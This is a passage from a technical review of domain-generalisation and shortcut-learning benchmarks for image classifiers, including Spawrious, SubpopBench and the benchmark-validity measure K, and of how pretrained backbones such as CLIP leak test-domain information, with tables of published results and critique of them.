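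|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 | 76.6 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 53.1 | 58.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 |
| GroupDRO | 80.6 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 72.6 | 63.5 |
| IRM | 75.5 | 76.4 | 74.9 | 76.2 | 67.8 | 60.9 | 71.9 | 60.6 |
| CORAL | 89.7 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 77.5 | 70.8 |
| CausIRL | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 85.8 | 63.2 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 70.5 |
| MMD-AAE | 78.8 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 80.6 | 59.4 | 54.4 | 70.2 | 71.9 |

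CausIRL and MMD-AAE match feature distributions across domains, as CORAL does, but measure the distance between those distributions differently. CORAL leads ERM by an average of 7.3 points with the larger backbone and 7.7 with the smaller one, compared with 0.9 points in DomainBed under the same selection rule. MMD-AAE ranks first with the smaller backbone but ties ERM with the larger one, so the ranking of methods depends on the network as well as the shortcut.

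ERM's errors correspond to the image backgrounds. In the hard one-to-one setting, its most common mistake is classifying dachshunds as Labradors, and the test dachshunds appear in snow, as the Labradors did in training.

It is less clear why CORAL does better. In the hard many-to-many setting, the training domains have different backgrounds, so matching their features encourages the network to ignore the scenery in general. In the medium setting, both training domains have the same four backgrounds in equal numbers and differ only in which breed of a pair appears on which background, yet CORAL still leads ERM by 12 points. This lead is useful, but it cannot come from detecting that the link between background and pair is unstable, because the link holds in both training domains.

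### Why a planted shortcut may do little harm

In the accuracy-on-the-line audit, Salaudeen and colleagues found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were positively related in most Spawrious settings. This is surprising because the dataset's test backgrounds are chosen to mislead models.

Part of the answer is that background alone cannot produce a very high in-distribution score. In the hard one-to-one setting, with equal amounts of data from both domains, the breed's own background appears in 92% of the pooled images, and the beach, which gives no information about the breed, appears in the other 8%. A model that used only the background would be right on the 92% and on a quarter of the rest, or 94% in total. To reach 99%, it would also have to recognise dogs on the beach. In the many-to-many settings, background alone gives only 50%, because in the pooled data it does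 not distinguish the two breeds in a pair. The models with the highest in-distribution accuracy must therefore be fairly good at recognising dogs, which also helps when the backgrounds change.

ERM's objective does not determine how much a network relies on the background either. A model that recognises every dog by its appearance makes no training errors, and nor does one that uses the background wherever it is informative and the dog's appearance only on the beach. The first would score 100% at test and the second 0%, but ERM's objective does not favour either. What the network learns depends on its architecture, its pretraining and which feature is easier to learn. ERM's 71% in the hard one-to-one setting suggests that the network uses both features, and that the dog's appearance usually determines its prediction.

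Label noise can change this. Sanyal and colleagues planted a correlation between label and domain in FMoW, the satellite image collection. With clean labels, models that did better in-distribution still did better out-of-distribution despite this shortcut. The relation turned negative when the researchers added wrong labels and trained the networks until they fitted those labels completely. When they stopped training earlier, it stayed positive even with the wrong labels.

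The results also depend on the strength of the correlation. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports significant gains over ERM only when the planted correlation was extreme and ERM relied on it so completely that it did worse than chance when the correlation was reversed. Even then, the other methods did far worse than a model trained on data without the shortcut.

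Spawrious can be useful for comparing algorithms even with a positive line. The methods in the table have almost the same in-distribution accuracy, but their test scores differ by up to 15 points within a setting.

### SubpopBench: four kinds of shift in twelve datasets

Tests with planted shortcuts can thus separate methods. SubpopBench provides the scores to examine whether they also rank the methods in the same order. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models on twelve datasets of images, text and medical records. Their paper gives the number of algorithms as 20, and a later analysis of the benchmark gives it as 22.

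Yang and colleagues divide an input $x$ into the features that define the label, $x_{\text{core}}$, and an attribute $a$ such as the background. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of label $y$ as

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

They assume that the relation in the first factor is the same in training and at test. A shortcut distorts the middle factor because the attribute is more common with one label in training than at test. The middle factor also changes when some attributes are rare in training. A large imbalance between classes distorts the last factor. In the fourth kind of shift, an attribute is missing from the training data altogether.

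On SubpopBench, existing algorithms improve worst-group accuracy under some of these shifts but not others. The benchmark is partly a test of shortcuts, because its paper marks only four of the twelve datasets as containing one: Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and a set of chest X-rays from several hospitals. The SubpopBench version of NICO++, which is not among the four, instead has rare classes, rare attributes and some class-attribute combinations with no training images.

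Yang and colleagues also found that selecting models by their accuracy on the worst class worked surprisingly well, even without group labels. However, raising worst-group accuracy tended to lower other measures, such as precision on the worst class (the share of a model's predictions of that class that are correct).

### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared the published SubpopBench scores across datasets. DFR (deep feature reweighting), which retrains the last layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. Across all 22 methods, worst-group accuracies on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

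They propose that a benchmark for shortcuts should meet three requirements:

- **ERM fails.** An ERM model should be much less accurate on some groups than on others. Bell and colleagues measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- **Methods score differently.** The measure here is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods, which is the benchmark's discriminative power.
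- **Similar benchmarks agree.** Two benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank methods similarly, and the agreement should fall as the problems become less alike.

To apply the third requirement, they need a measure of similarity. Theirs is $K$, the difficulty that the shortcut adds to the task:

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

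$X_{\text{worst}}$ and $Y_{\text{worst}}$ are the inputs and correct labels of the worst group in the test set. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is an ordinary ERM model, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with more weight on small groups. Each example's weight is the size of the training set divided by the size of the example's group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 4,795/56 ≈ 86, and a landbird on land gets 1.4. $K$ is zero if reweighting makes no difference, and large if the reweighted model gives the correct labels a much higher probability than ERM does. A large $K$ means that the shortcut was a major obstacle.

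Waterbirds has a $K$ of 1.32. $K$ seems to be an average over images, because its values are so small. If so, the reweighted model assigns about 3.7 times as much probability as ERM to the correct label on a typical worst-group image.

Bell and colleagues checked $K$ by altering the datasets. $K$ rose when they strengthened the correlation between label and attribute in Waterbirds or CelebA, and fell when they covered the backgrounds of Waterbirds with noise. Adding noise to the birds raised $K$, because a network depends more on the background when the bird is obscured. Counting how often label and attribute occur together would miss both effects of noise. The results barely changed when GroupDRO replaced reweighting, and the two versions of $K$ had a correlation of 0.97.

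Two new datasets served as further checks. Citybirds is Waterbirds with streets and fields as backgrounds, and it has the same $K$. Animals vs. Plants (AvP) has photos from Asia and Europe, with region as the supposed shortcut. A simple classifier could identify the region no better than chance, so the shortcut should do no harm, and $K$ is only 0.22.

### Separating methods and ranking them correctly

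Bell and colleagues followed SubpopBench's procedure, trying 16 random hyperparameter settings per method and running the best one three times. They chose models by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table's last column shows how much the correlation between a benchmark's scores and another's falls for each unit of difference in $K$, so a higher value is better.

| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM's spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement measure |
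|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI: do two sentences contradict each other? | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| AvP | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG: nine classes of object | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| CheXpert: chest X-rays | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
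| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. The methods' results are spread twice as widely on MultiNLI as on Waterbirds, but MultiNLI's agreement with other benchmarks does not depend on how similar they are to it. A wide spread therefore does not show that a benchmark ranks methods by how well they deal with shortcuts, because methods can also differ when one trains badly on a particular kind of data or when the groups differ in size.

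A standard deviation can be large even when almost all methods tie. If 21 methods scored the same and the 22nd scored 50 points lower, the standard deviation would be 10.7, close to MultiNLI's. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can affect their measure.

They set no minimum spread. They reject ImageNetBG at 2.16, but say that AvP passes this requirement at 2.96 and treat MetaShift as valid at 2.95. Nothing in the data justifies putting the minimum between 2.16 and 2.95. A useful minimum would depend on the noise between runs, since a spread of three points is informative if reruns differ by half a point but not if they differ by three.

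Another weakness of the verdict on ImageNetBG is that SubpopBench has no labels for the backgrounds in that dataset, so its "groups" are just the nine classes. The low spread of 0.65 shows that ERM is about equally accurate on all nine, but not whether it fails on objects with unusual backgrounds. $K$ has the same limitation, because without background labels the reweighted model can only balance the classes. A researcher who suspects a shortcut but has no labels for it therefore can't use $K$ to find out how much harm the shortcut does.

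The case against MultiNLI is also weaker than the table suggests. $K$ depends on the network, and Bell and colleagues note that values from their image network, ResNet-50, are not comparable with values from their text network, BERT. They leave CivilComments out of a later test for this reason. But the only other text benchmark in the table is CivilComments, so MultiNLI's agreement measure must rest mainly on comparisons with image datasets. (MultiNLI's makers did not design it as a test of shortcuts, and Bell and colleagues say their criticism is of its later use.)

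Waterbirds and NICO++ may disagree partly because of noise. In the reruns on NICO++, GroupDRO scored 33.33, ReSample 35.56 and the best method 37.78. These scores are 1/45 apart, as they would be if each of the three runs were scored on a worst group of about 15 images. The best method would then have classified only two more of the 45 images correctly than GroupDRO. A ranking based on such small differences can easily put a good method near the bottom. The reruns also changed the winner on Waterbirds from DFR to LISA, which blends pairs of training examples to weaken the link between label and attribute.

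### When agreement comes from something else

Agreement between benchmarks is only indirect evidence that they measure resistance to shortcuts, because they may agree for other reasons. Waterbirds and Citybirds have the highest agreement measures in the table, but they contain the same birds, pasted in the same way, in groups of the same sizes. A method that suited those birds or group sizes would do well on both. Each dataset also has a near-copy with an identical $K$, which probably makes its agreement look more dependent on $K$ than it otherwise would.

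The definition of $K$ adds to this problem because $K$ measures how much reweighting helps on the worst group, and reweighting is one of the 22 methods that the benchmarks rank. Two datasets with a similar $K$ therefore already roughly agree on how reweighting compares with ERM, and probably also on how other methods that rebalance groups compare with it. Some of the agreement would appear even if ERM failed because of small groups rather than a shortcut.

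*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank AI models and finds that safety benchmarks often correlate more strongly with tests of capability than with each other. For example, one test of bias correlates at 0.57 with a test of matching records, which is nominally about reasoning. This may be because generally stronger models do better on both. The shortcut benchmarks could also share a common factor, such as how well a method trains with few examples, which could make their agreement misleading.

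### Choosing a method from the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest using $K$ to choose a method for a new dataset. They would calculate the dataset's $K$, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that did best there. They tested this by treating each dataset in turn as the new one. They compared the results with those of GroupDRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and ReSample, which had the best average over the valid ones. ReSample draws training examples so that all groups appear equally often. The table gives worst-group accuracy and includes Dollar Street, a collection of household photos from different regions of the world.

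| New dataset | GroupDRO | ReSample | Choice from closest benchmark | Closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | 87.41 | CheXpert |
| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | 73.95 | Citybirds |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | 88.52 | Waterbirds |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | 71.09 | Waterbirds |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | 72.31 | Colored MNIST |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | 35.56 | MetaShift |
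| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | 86.68 | Citybirds |
| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | 59.25 | NICO++ |
| Average (calculated) | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 | |

Choosing by the closest benchmark gave better results than ReSample on five of the eight datasets, worse results on two, and a tie on one. If the two were equally good, five or more wins in the seven untied comparisons would happen by chance 23% of the time. Choosing by the closest benchmark averaged half a point lower than ReSample because it did 7.7 points worse on MetaShift. Without MetaShift, its average would be half a point higher than ReSample's.

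The failure on MetaShift shows how fragile the rule can be. MetaShift's $K$ is 0.18, and the closest valid benchmark, Colored MNIST, is 0.62 away. NICO++, with a $K$ of −0.47, is only slightly further away, and choosing it would have led to a different method. AvP is much closer, but Bell and colleagues had ruled it out. Waterbirds and Citybirds, where the rule succeeded, are also easier than a real user's problem because each is the other's closest match.

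These results support using ReSample or GroupDRO by default more than they support choosing by $K$. Bell and colleagues also list these two methods among those with consistently high scores, along with reweighting and CRT, which retrains the classifier on balanced data.

### Five correction methods with eight examples per rare group

In the tests so far, methods had at least a moderate amount of labelled data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five ways of correcting a model that already relies on a shortcut, using only 1,000 images for training and validation combined. Its datasets were coloured squares, celebrity faces with a watermark or gender as the shortcut, tissue from two Camelyon17 hospitals, and ovarian follicles, whose size is naturally linked to their stage of growth. Waterbirds was not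 included.

All the datasets except the follicles come in two variants. In the symmetric variant, 98% of the images in each class have the shortcut value typical of that class. In the asymmetric variant, this is true of only one class, and the other is split evenly between the shortcut values. Each rare group has eight images for training and two for validation.

Besides DFR and GroupDRO, Delzer and Bender tested three methods that use explanations of a model's decisions. P-ClArC removes the direction in the network's features that represents the shortcut, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for reacting to that direction. CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation) alters each image until the model's answer changes. A teacher then checks whether the correct answer has also changed. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label.

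The scores are average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups.

| Method | All nine variants (calculated) | Camelyon17, symmetric | Camelyon17, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64.7 | 55.3 | 75.4 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 63.2 | 81.8 |
| GroupDRO | 71.3 | 72.6 | 81.0 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 72.1 | 81.5 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 81.3 | 75.1 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 78.7 | 75.4 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine variants. Bender is one of its inventors. The comparison also gave CFKD an advantage, because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on data without the shortcut. The other four methods had no such teacher, but they did receive the correct group labels, which CFKD doesn't need. When Delzer and Bender replaced those labels with estimates from an automatic tool, scores mostly fell. For the faces with gender as the shortcut, the tool found no usable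 groups.

DFR did well on Waterbirds but had a low average here, possibly because of the images used for retraining. The recommended procedure is to retrain the last layer on held-out images, but on most of these datasets DFR had to reuse 32 training images. The networks usually classified all 32 correctly already, which left almost no error to learn from. On the follicles, with 372 images for retraining, DFR raised accuracy by ten points and came second.

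The two Camelyon17 columns have nearly opposite rankings, although the images, hospitals and shortcut are the same. Of the five methods, RR-ClArC ranks first and DFR last in the symmetric variant, and they swap places in the asymmetric one. The reversal could be a real effect of how the shortcut is distributed between the classes, or it could come from model selection, because with two validation images in a rare group, a single image changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points.

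## Pretrained models: whether the test domain is still unseen

Most of the image benchmarks described so far start from a network pretrained on other images. DomainBed, for example, uses a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million labelled images, most of them photographs. So when the photos in PACS are the test domain, the network has already learned what dogs and elephants look like in photographs.

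The problem is larger with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Sketches and clip art are common there, so hiding the PACS sketches doesn't keep sketches out of CLIP's training data. Accuracy on the hidden domain then depends both on what the algorithm learned from the training domains and on what the backbone learned in pretraining. This is another possible reason for a tie, because if the backbone's features already work well on the hidden domain, all algorithms that leave them mostly intact should score about the same.

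### How far ERM moves without a new algorithm

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ran ERM with the smaller ResNet-18, and report that ResNet-50 raised average accuracy by 3.7 points. This understates the effect, because their average includes the two MNIST datasets, for which the network stayed the same. On the other five datasets, ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy by 5.3 points, from 58.0% to 63.3%. Replacing ERM with CORAL, the best alternative in DomainBed, adds only 1.3 points on the same five.

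Better training shifts the baseline about as much. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version of ERM that Napoli and Borin later tested on motion-sensor data. It starts from newer pretrained weights, trains the last layer first and averages the network's weights. It also trains until validation accuracy stops improving, then trains again with the validation images included. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, it updates only the attention layers.

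The table compares these changes, using averages over the five datasets.

| Change | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM to CORAL, ResNet-50 (calculated) | 63.3 | 64.6 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, ERM (calculated) | 58.0 | 63.3 | 5.3 |
| ERM to ERM++, ResNet-50 | 64.2 | 68.9 | 4.7 |
| ERM to ERM++, ViT-B | 61.1 | 78.6 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet weights to DINOv2 weights, ERM++ with ViT-B | 65.3 | 78.6 | 13.3 |

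Teterwak and colleagues summarise the gains as over 5% with ResNet-50 and over 15% with the transformer. The ResNet-50 gain is slightly below 5 points against the ERM scores in their own table and 5.6 points against DomainBed's. The transformer's gain is large partly because its baseline is weak. Zero-shot CLIP, which is not trained on the benchmark and picks the class name whose text representation is closest to the image's, averages 68.3 on these five datasets, seven points more than the ERM transformer trained on them.

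The last row of the table changes only the starting weights, with the same recipe and type of network. DINOv2, pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images, scores 13 points higher than a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. That gain is about ten times CORAL's lead over ERM.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy should usually generalise best. In the ERM++ experiments, however, a ResNet-50 with 80.4% ImageNet accuracy averaged 62.3 on the benchmark, while the standard ResNet-50, with 76.1%, averaged 66.6.

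Other methods also add less to a better baseline. MIRO, which penalises a network for moving away from its pretrained features, adds 1.7 points to ERM but 0.5 to ERM++. DIWA, which averages the weights of many separately trained networks, adds 3.8 points to ERM but 0.4 to ERM++. These methods can still compete with ERM++, which scores 67.7 without the validation images in its training data, slightly below the 68.1 of MIRO combined with SWAD, another way of averaging weights. None of these methods looks for stable features by comparing the training domains, so their gains are not evidence that doing so works.

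### Frozen networks and the distance from ImageNet

A strong backbone is a problem for the benchmark only if it replaces learning from the training domains. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024), Yu, Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this by training ResNet-50 in two ways. They either updated the whole network or froze everything except the last layer, so that the training domains could not change the features. They also measured how far each hidden domain is from ImageNet with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two image collections have more similar statistics.

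| Hidden domain | Distance from ImageNet | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real-world photos | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| Office-Home, art | 62 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
| Office-Home, product pictures | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| Office-Home, clip art | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| PACS, photos | 104 | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS, art | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

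On three of the Office-Home domains, the frozen network does better than the one that adapted to the training data, and on the PACS photos the two perform equally well. An algorithm that does well on these domains may just be good at preserving the ImageNet features. On the PACS sketches, however, adapting the features to the training domains adds 31 points. With an ImageNet backbone, holding out the sketches therefore still tests what a network can learn from art, cartoons and photos, but holding out the photos hardly tests what it can learn from the other domains.

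Yu and colleagues call this leakage of test information and recommend training from scratch or starting from self-supervised weights, which are learned from images without labels. With a self-supervised ResNet-50, training the whole network on Office-Home gives 57.3%, against 43.4% for training the last layer alone, so the suspicious pattern disappears. The leakage may remain, though, because the self-supervised network was trained on the same ImageNet photos, and the frozen version may do badly just because its features need more adjustment before a linear layer can use them. SimCLR, one of the self-supervised networks they tried, scores only 11.8% when frozen.

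If leakage had caused the near-tie, the algorithms' scores should differ more with the new weights. The researchers reran ERM and nine other algorithms on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, NICO++ and DomainNet. The table shows four of them.

| Starting network | ERM | CORAL | RSC | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 69.6 | 70.9 | 69.0 | 72.9 |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised | 65.7 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 69.0 |
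| ViT-B/16, self-supervised | 71.8 | 71.9 | 72.0 | 73.8 |

CORAL's lead over ERM grows to two points with the self-supervised ResNet-50, and RSC moves from behind ERM to ahead of it. But with the self-supervised transformer, eight of the ten algorithms, including CORAL and RSC, are within 0.8 points of each other. RSC ranks second but leads ERM by only 0.2 points, so its high rank means little. Only SWAD is clearly ahead under all three conditions. Replacing the supervised weights is therefore not enough to end the near-tie.

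The argument for self-supervised weights also rests on rank correlations. The ranking of algorithms trained from scratch correlates at 0.58 and 0.60 with their rankings under the two self-supervised networks, but at only 0.26 with their ranking under the supervised one. With ten algorithms, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of the three is clearly different from zero or from the others.

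They also recommend testing each trained model on several hidden domains at once. DomainBed tunes a separate model for each hidden domain, so a researcher who knows the test results can choose search ranges that suit that domain while still following the selection rule. Finding settings that suit several domains together is harder. On one half of NICO++, choosing settings by test accuracy gained 1.26 points with one test domain and 0.72 with three. On the other half, the gain shrank from 0.49 to 0.10. The pattern was the same on DomainNet, with smaller gains. This remedy is easy to apply, but with a four-domain dataset, researchers can't hide three domains and still have several for training.

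### CLIP without drawings

Frozen networks give only indirect evidence about a backbone's pretraining data. For CLIP, researchers can search LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images much like the one OpenAI used to train it. Teterwak and colleagues looked there for copies of 200 images from each benchmark dataset. They found copies of 8% of the Office-Home images, 9% of the PACS images and 7.5% of the DomainNet images, but none of the images from VLCS, Terra Incognita or two WILDS datasets.

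Other images from the test domain are a bigger problem than copies of the test images. Earlier work had removed near-copies of test images from CLIP's training data and found that the model still did well. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this left millions of other drawings in the data. A model that has seen a million sketches is familiar with sketches even if none of them is in the test set. They called this domain contamination and measured its effect by retraining CLIP without such images.

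To do this, they first had to sort the about 200 million web images left in LAION-400M after removing duplicates. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous. Renditions are pictures with flat or simplified textures, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They then trained classifiers on most of these labels and tuned them so that 98% of the images classed as natural or as renditions were classed correctly. This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. At least 7.9% of the web images are renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

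The researchers trained one CLIP model from scratch on the natural images and other CLIP models on equally large sets that included renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because several contained images from the wrong domain. The scores are averages over five natural test sets and seven sets of renditions, all from ImageNet's variants and DomainNet.

| 57 million training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
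|---|---|---|
| natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| natural images, 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions falls by more than half while accuracy on natural images is slightly higher, so generally poorer training data can't explain the drop. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would close the gap. If anything, the experiment underestimates the effect, because a classifier with 98% precision still leaves about a million unsuitable images in the natural set.

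The model still learned something transferable from photographs. Its 17.8% accuracy is far above chance on test sets with hundreds of classes, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on them. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP trained without renditions generalises to them about as well as models trained on ImageNet. On this evidence, CLIP's high score on held-out sketches comes largely from the sketches in its training data.

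Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, used less compute by making an already trained CLIP model forget a domain. They trained it further to make its features for DomainNet images indistinguishable from its features for random noise, and included ordinary captioned images to try to preserve its other abilities. Accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on DomainNet's sketches and from 64.3% to 53.0% on its clip art. Average accuracy on 33 other datasets also fell, from 51.1% to 45.5%, so the procedure damaged the model in general, and the drop on sketches overstates the effect of forgetting sketches.

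The same study suggests that unfamiliar classes may matter more than unfamiliar styles. Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on the 33 datasets. Fine-tuning helped less on datasets further from ImageNet. The correlation was −0.76 when they measured distance by both images and class names, −0.61 with class names alone, and −0.10 with images alone. PACS withholds a drawing style from training but keeps the same seven kinds of object, so it may be an easy test for such a model even if the style is new to it.

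### Test images that pretraining already handles

Training CLIP again is expensive, and few groups can do it for every benchmark. A cheaper option is to divide the test images by how well the pretrained model already deals with them. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, did this for five DomainBed datasets. For an image $I$ with the label text $T$, such as "a photo of a dog", they calculate

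$$\text{alignment}(I,T)=\frac{\langle f_I(I),\,f_T(T)\rangle}{\|f_I(I)\|\;\|f_T(T)\|},$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the pretrained model's image and text encoders. This is the cosine of the angle between the two representations, and it is high when the model already associates the image with its correct label. The calculation takes place before any training on the benchmark.

The researchers discarded images with a score below 0.15, because too many of them had wrong labels, and images above 0.4, because these often contained the class name as written text. They divided the rest at 0.21, where the accuracy of existing methods began to rise. They call the two parts "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining", but the score only measures how well the model learned to connect such images with their labels, not whether the images, or anything like them, were in the pretraining data. When the researchers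 searched the pretraining data for similar images, the similarity of the closest match predicted accuracy much less well than the alignment score did.

All methods in the next table start from the same CLIP model, a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M. CLIPood fine-tunes it while keeping its weights and outputs close to those of the original model. Parameter averaging is the averaging step from ERM++.

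| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero-shot, no training on the benchmark | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| parameter averaging | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| MIRO with parameter averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| trained on the test domain too | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

ERM again leaves the model six points worse over all images than it was before training. Most of the loss is on images that the model could already classify, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning overwrites useful features. CORAL does no better than ERM here. The successful methods are those that limit how much the network changes.

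Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretraining and learn little new from the training domains. On well-aligned images, CLIPood closes 68% of the gap between ERM and the model also trained on the test domain, but it closes only 35% on poorly aligned ones. It still beats ERM by ten points on the poorly aligned images, so its advantage is not limited to what CLIP learned in pretraining.

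Poorly aligned images are also harder because the object is often small or surrounded by other things, and because some labels are probably still wrong. Even the model trained on the test domain scores 15 points lower on them, while CLIPood scores 28 points lower. Roughly half of CLIPood's drop may therefore be unrelated to the domain being unseen.

The averages also depend heavily on one dataset. On the poorly aligned images of Terra Incognita, CLIPood scores 19.9%, while the model trained on the test domain scores 83.2%. This gap accounts for about two thirds of the total gap over the five datasets. On Office-Home, CLIPood beats the model trained on the test domain by two points. Terra Incognita's wildlife-camera images are therefore still a hard test for a CLIP backbone, while Office-Home leaves little room for improvement.

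### Current vision-language backbones

By late 2025, ERM scored so high on PACS that other algorithms had little room to improve on it. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained by ERM on the pooled domains scores 95.0% with a small CLIP model and 98.6% with a large one, which leaves at most 1.4 points to gain with the large model. The paper's method, which gives the classifier information about the domain, adds 0.4 points with the small model and nothing with the large one. It adds 1.4 and 1.6 points with small models from the DINOv2 and DINOv3 families, where ERM scores lower.

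Scores on ImageNet's variants are further from the maximum, but the newer methods score almost the same. *ProCAP* (2026) compares methods for prompt learning, which adjusts the text input that represents each class instead of retraining all of CLIP. The methods train on ImageNet and are scored on four variants: new photos, sketches, difficult photos and artistic renditions. CLIP averages 57.2 without this training, and CoOp, from 2022, raises the average to 59.3. Eight methods published between 2023 and 2026 score between 60.3 and 60.9. Since the comparison gives no margins of error, there is little basis for ranking these eight.

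Some recent work uses the benchmarks for a different problem. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) evaluates its method on benchmarks including PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet, but the method uses no data from the training domains and instead adapts CLIP with unlabelled images from the test domain. Its results can show how well CLIP adapts, but not how well an algorithm learns from several domains.

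That kind of learning is also hard to isolate when CLIP guides the training. In *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that the features of image encoders, including CLIP's and DINOv2's, reveal which PACS style a picture has, while text features barely do. They therefore train an image network to match CLIP's fixed representation of each class name. This is a sensible way to discard style, but the text encoder learned those representations from captioned web images, so a gain on PACS still depends partly on the pretraining.

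*Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) argues that the usual benchmarks have too few classes and images to test models like CLIP properly, and adds a test made from ImageNet data. More classes would make the test harder without making it new to a model trained on the web.

Current pretrained models can still perform poorly on field data. In *Who Needs Labels?* (2026), frozen features from SigLIP2, a newer vision-language model, give an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 11.3 on unseen iWildCam cameras. Further training on wildlife images without species labels raises this to 16.9, and adding the images' metadata raises it to 21.4.

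### The reply from practice

Few people who need an image classifier would train one from scratch rather than download a pretrained network, so a benchmark that forbids pretraining seems to measure something that nobody will use. Yu and colleagues partly agree. They think someone who wants the highest accuracy in a new domain should use the strongest weights available, but that testing whether an algorithm generalises from its training domains requires weights that contain less information about the test domain.

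A score that shows a model works well on a test domain may not help to compare domain-generalisation algorithms. An accuracy of 98.6% on PACS is excellent for someone who wants to recognise sketched animals, whether or not CLIP had seen sketches before. But it is nearly useless for choosing between IRM and ERM, because it does not depend on what either method does with several training domains.

Tests without pretraining may not help a user with a supervised backbone choose an algorithm, since the rank correlation of 0.26 suggests that the order of algorithms trained from scratch is a poor predictor of their order with such a backbone. PACS and VLCS are also too small to train a modern network from scratch.

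The conflict is smallest for data that is rare on the web. Teterwak and colleagues tested ERM++ on tissue patches and satellite images from WILDS. Zero-shot CLIP scored 55.3% on the tissue, where guessing scores about 50%, and 19.7% on the satellite images. After training with ERM++, a DINOv2 backbone reached 95.9% on the tissue and 54.8% on the satellite images, compared with 89.4% and 48.1% for a ResNet-50. A hospital would be right to use the stronger backbone, and most of what the model has learned about tumours must still come from the training hospitals.

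## How to build a benchmark around a known failure

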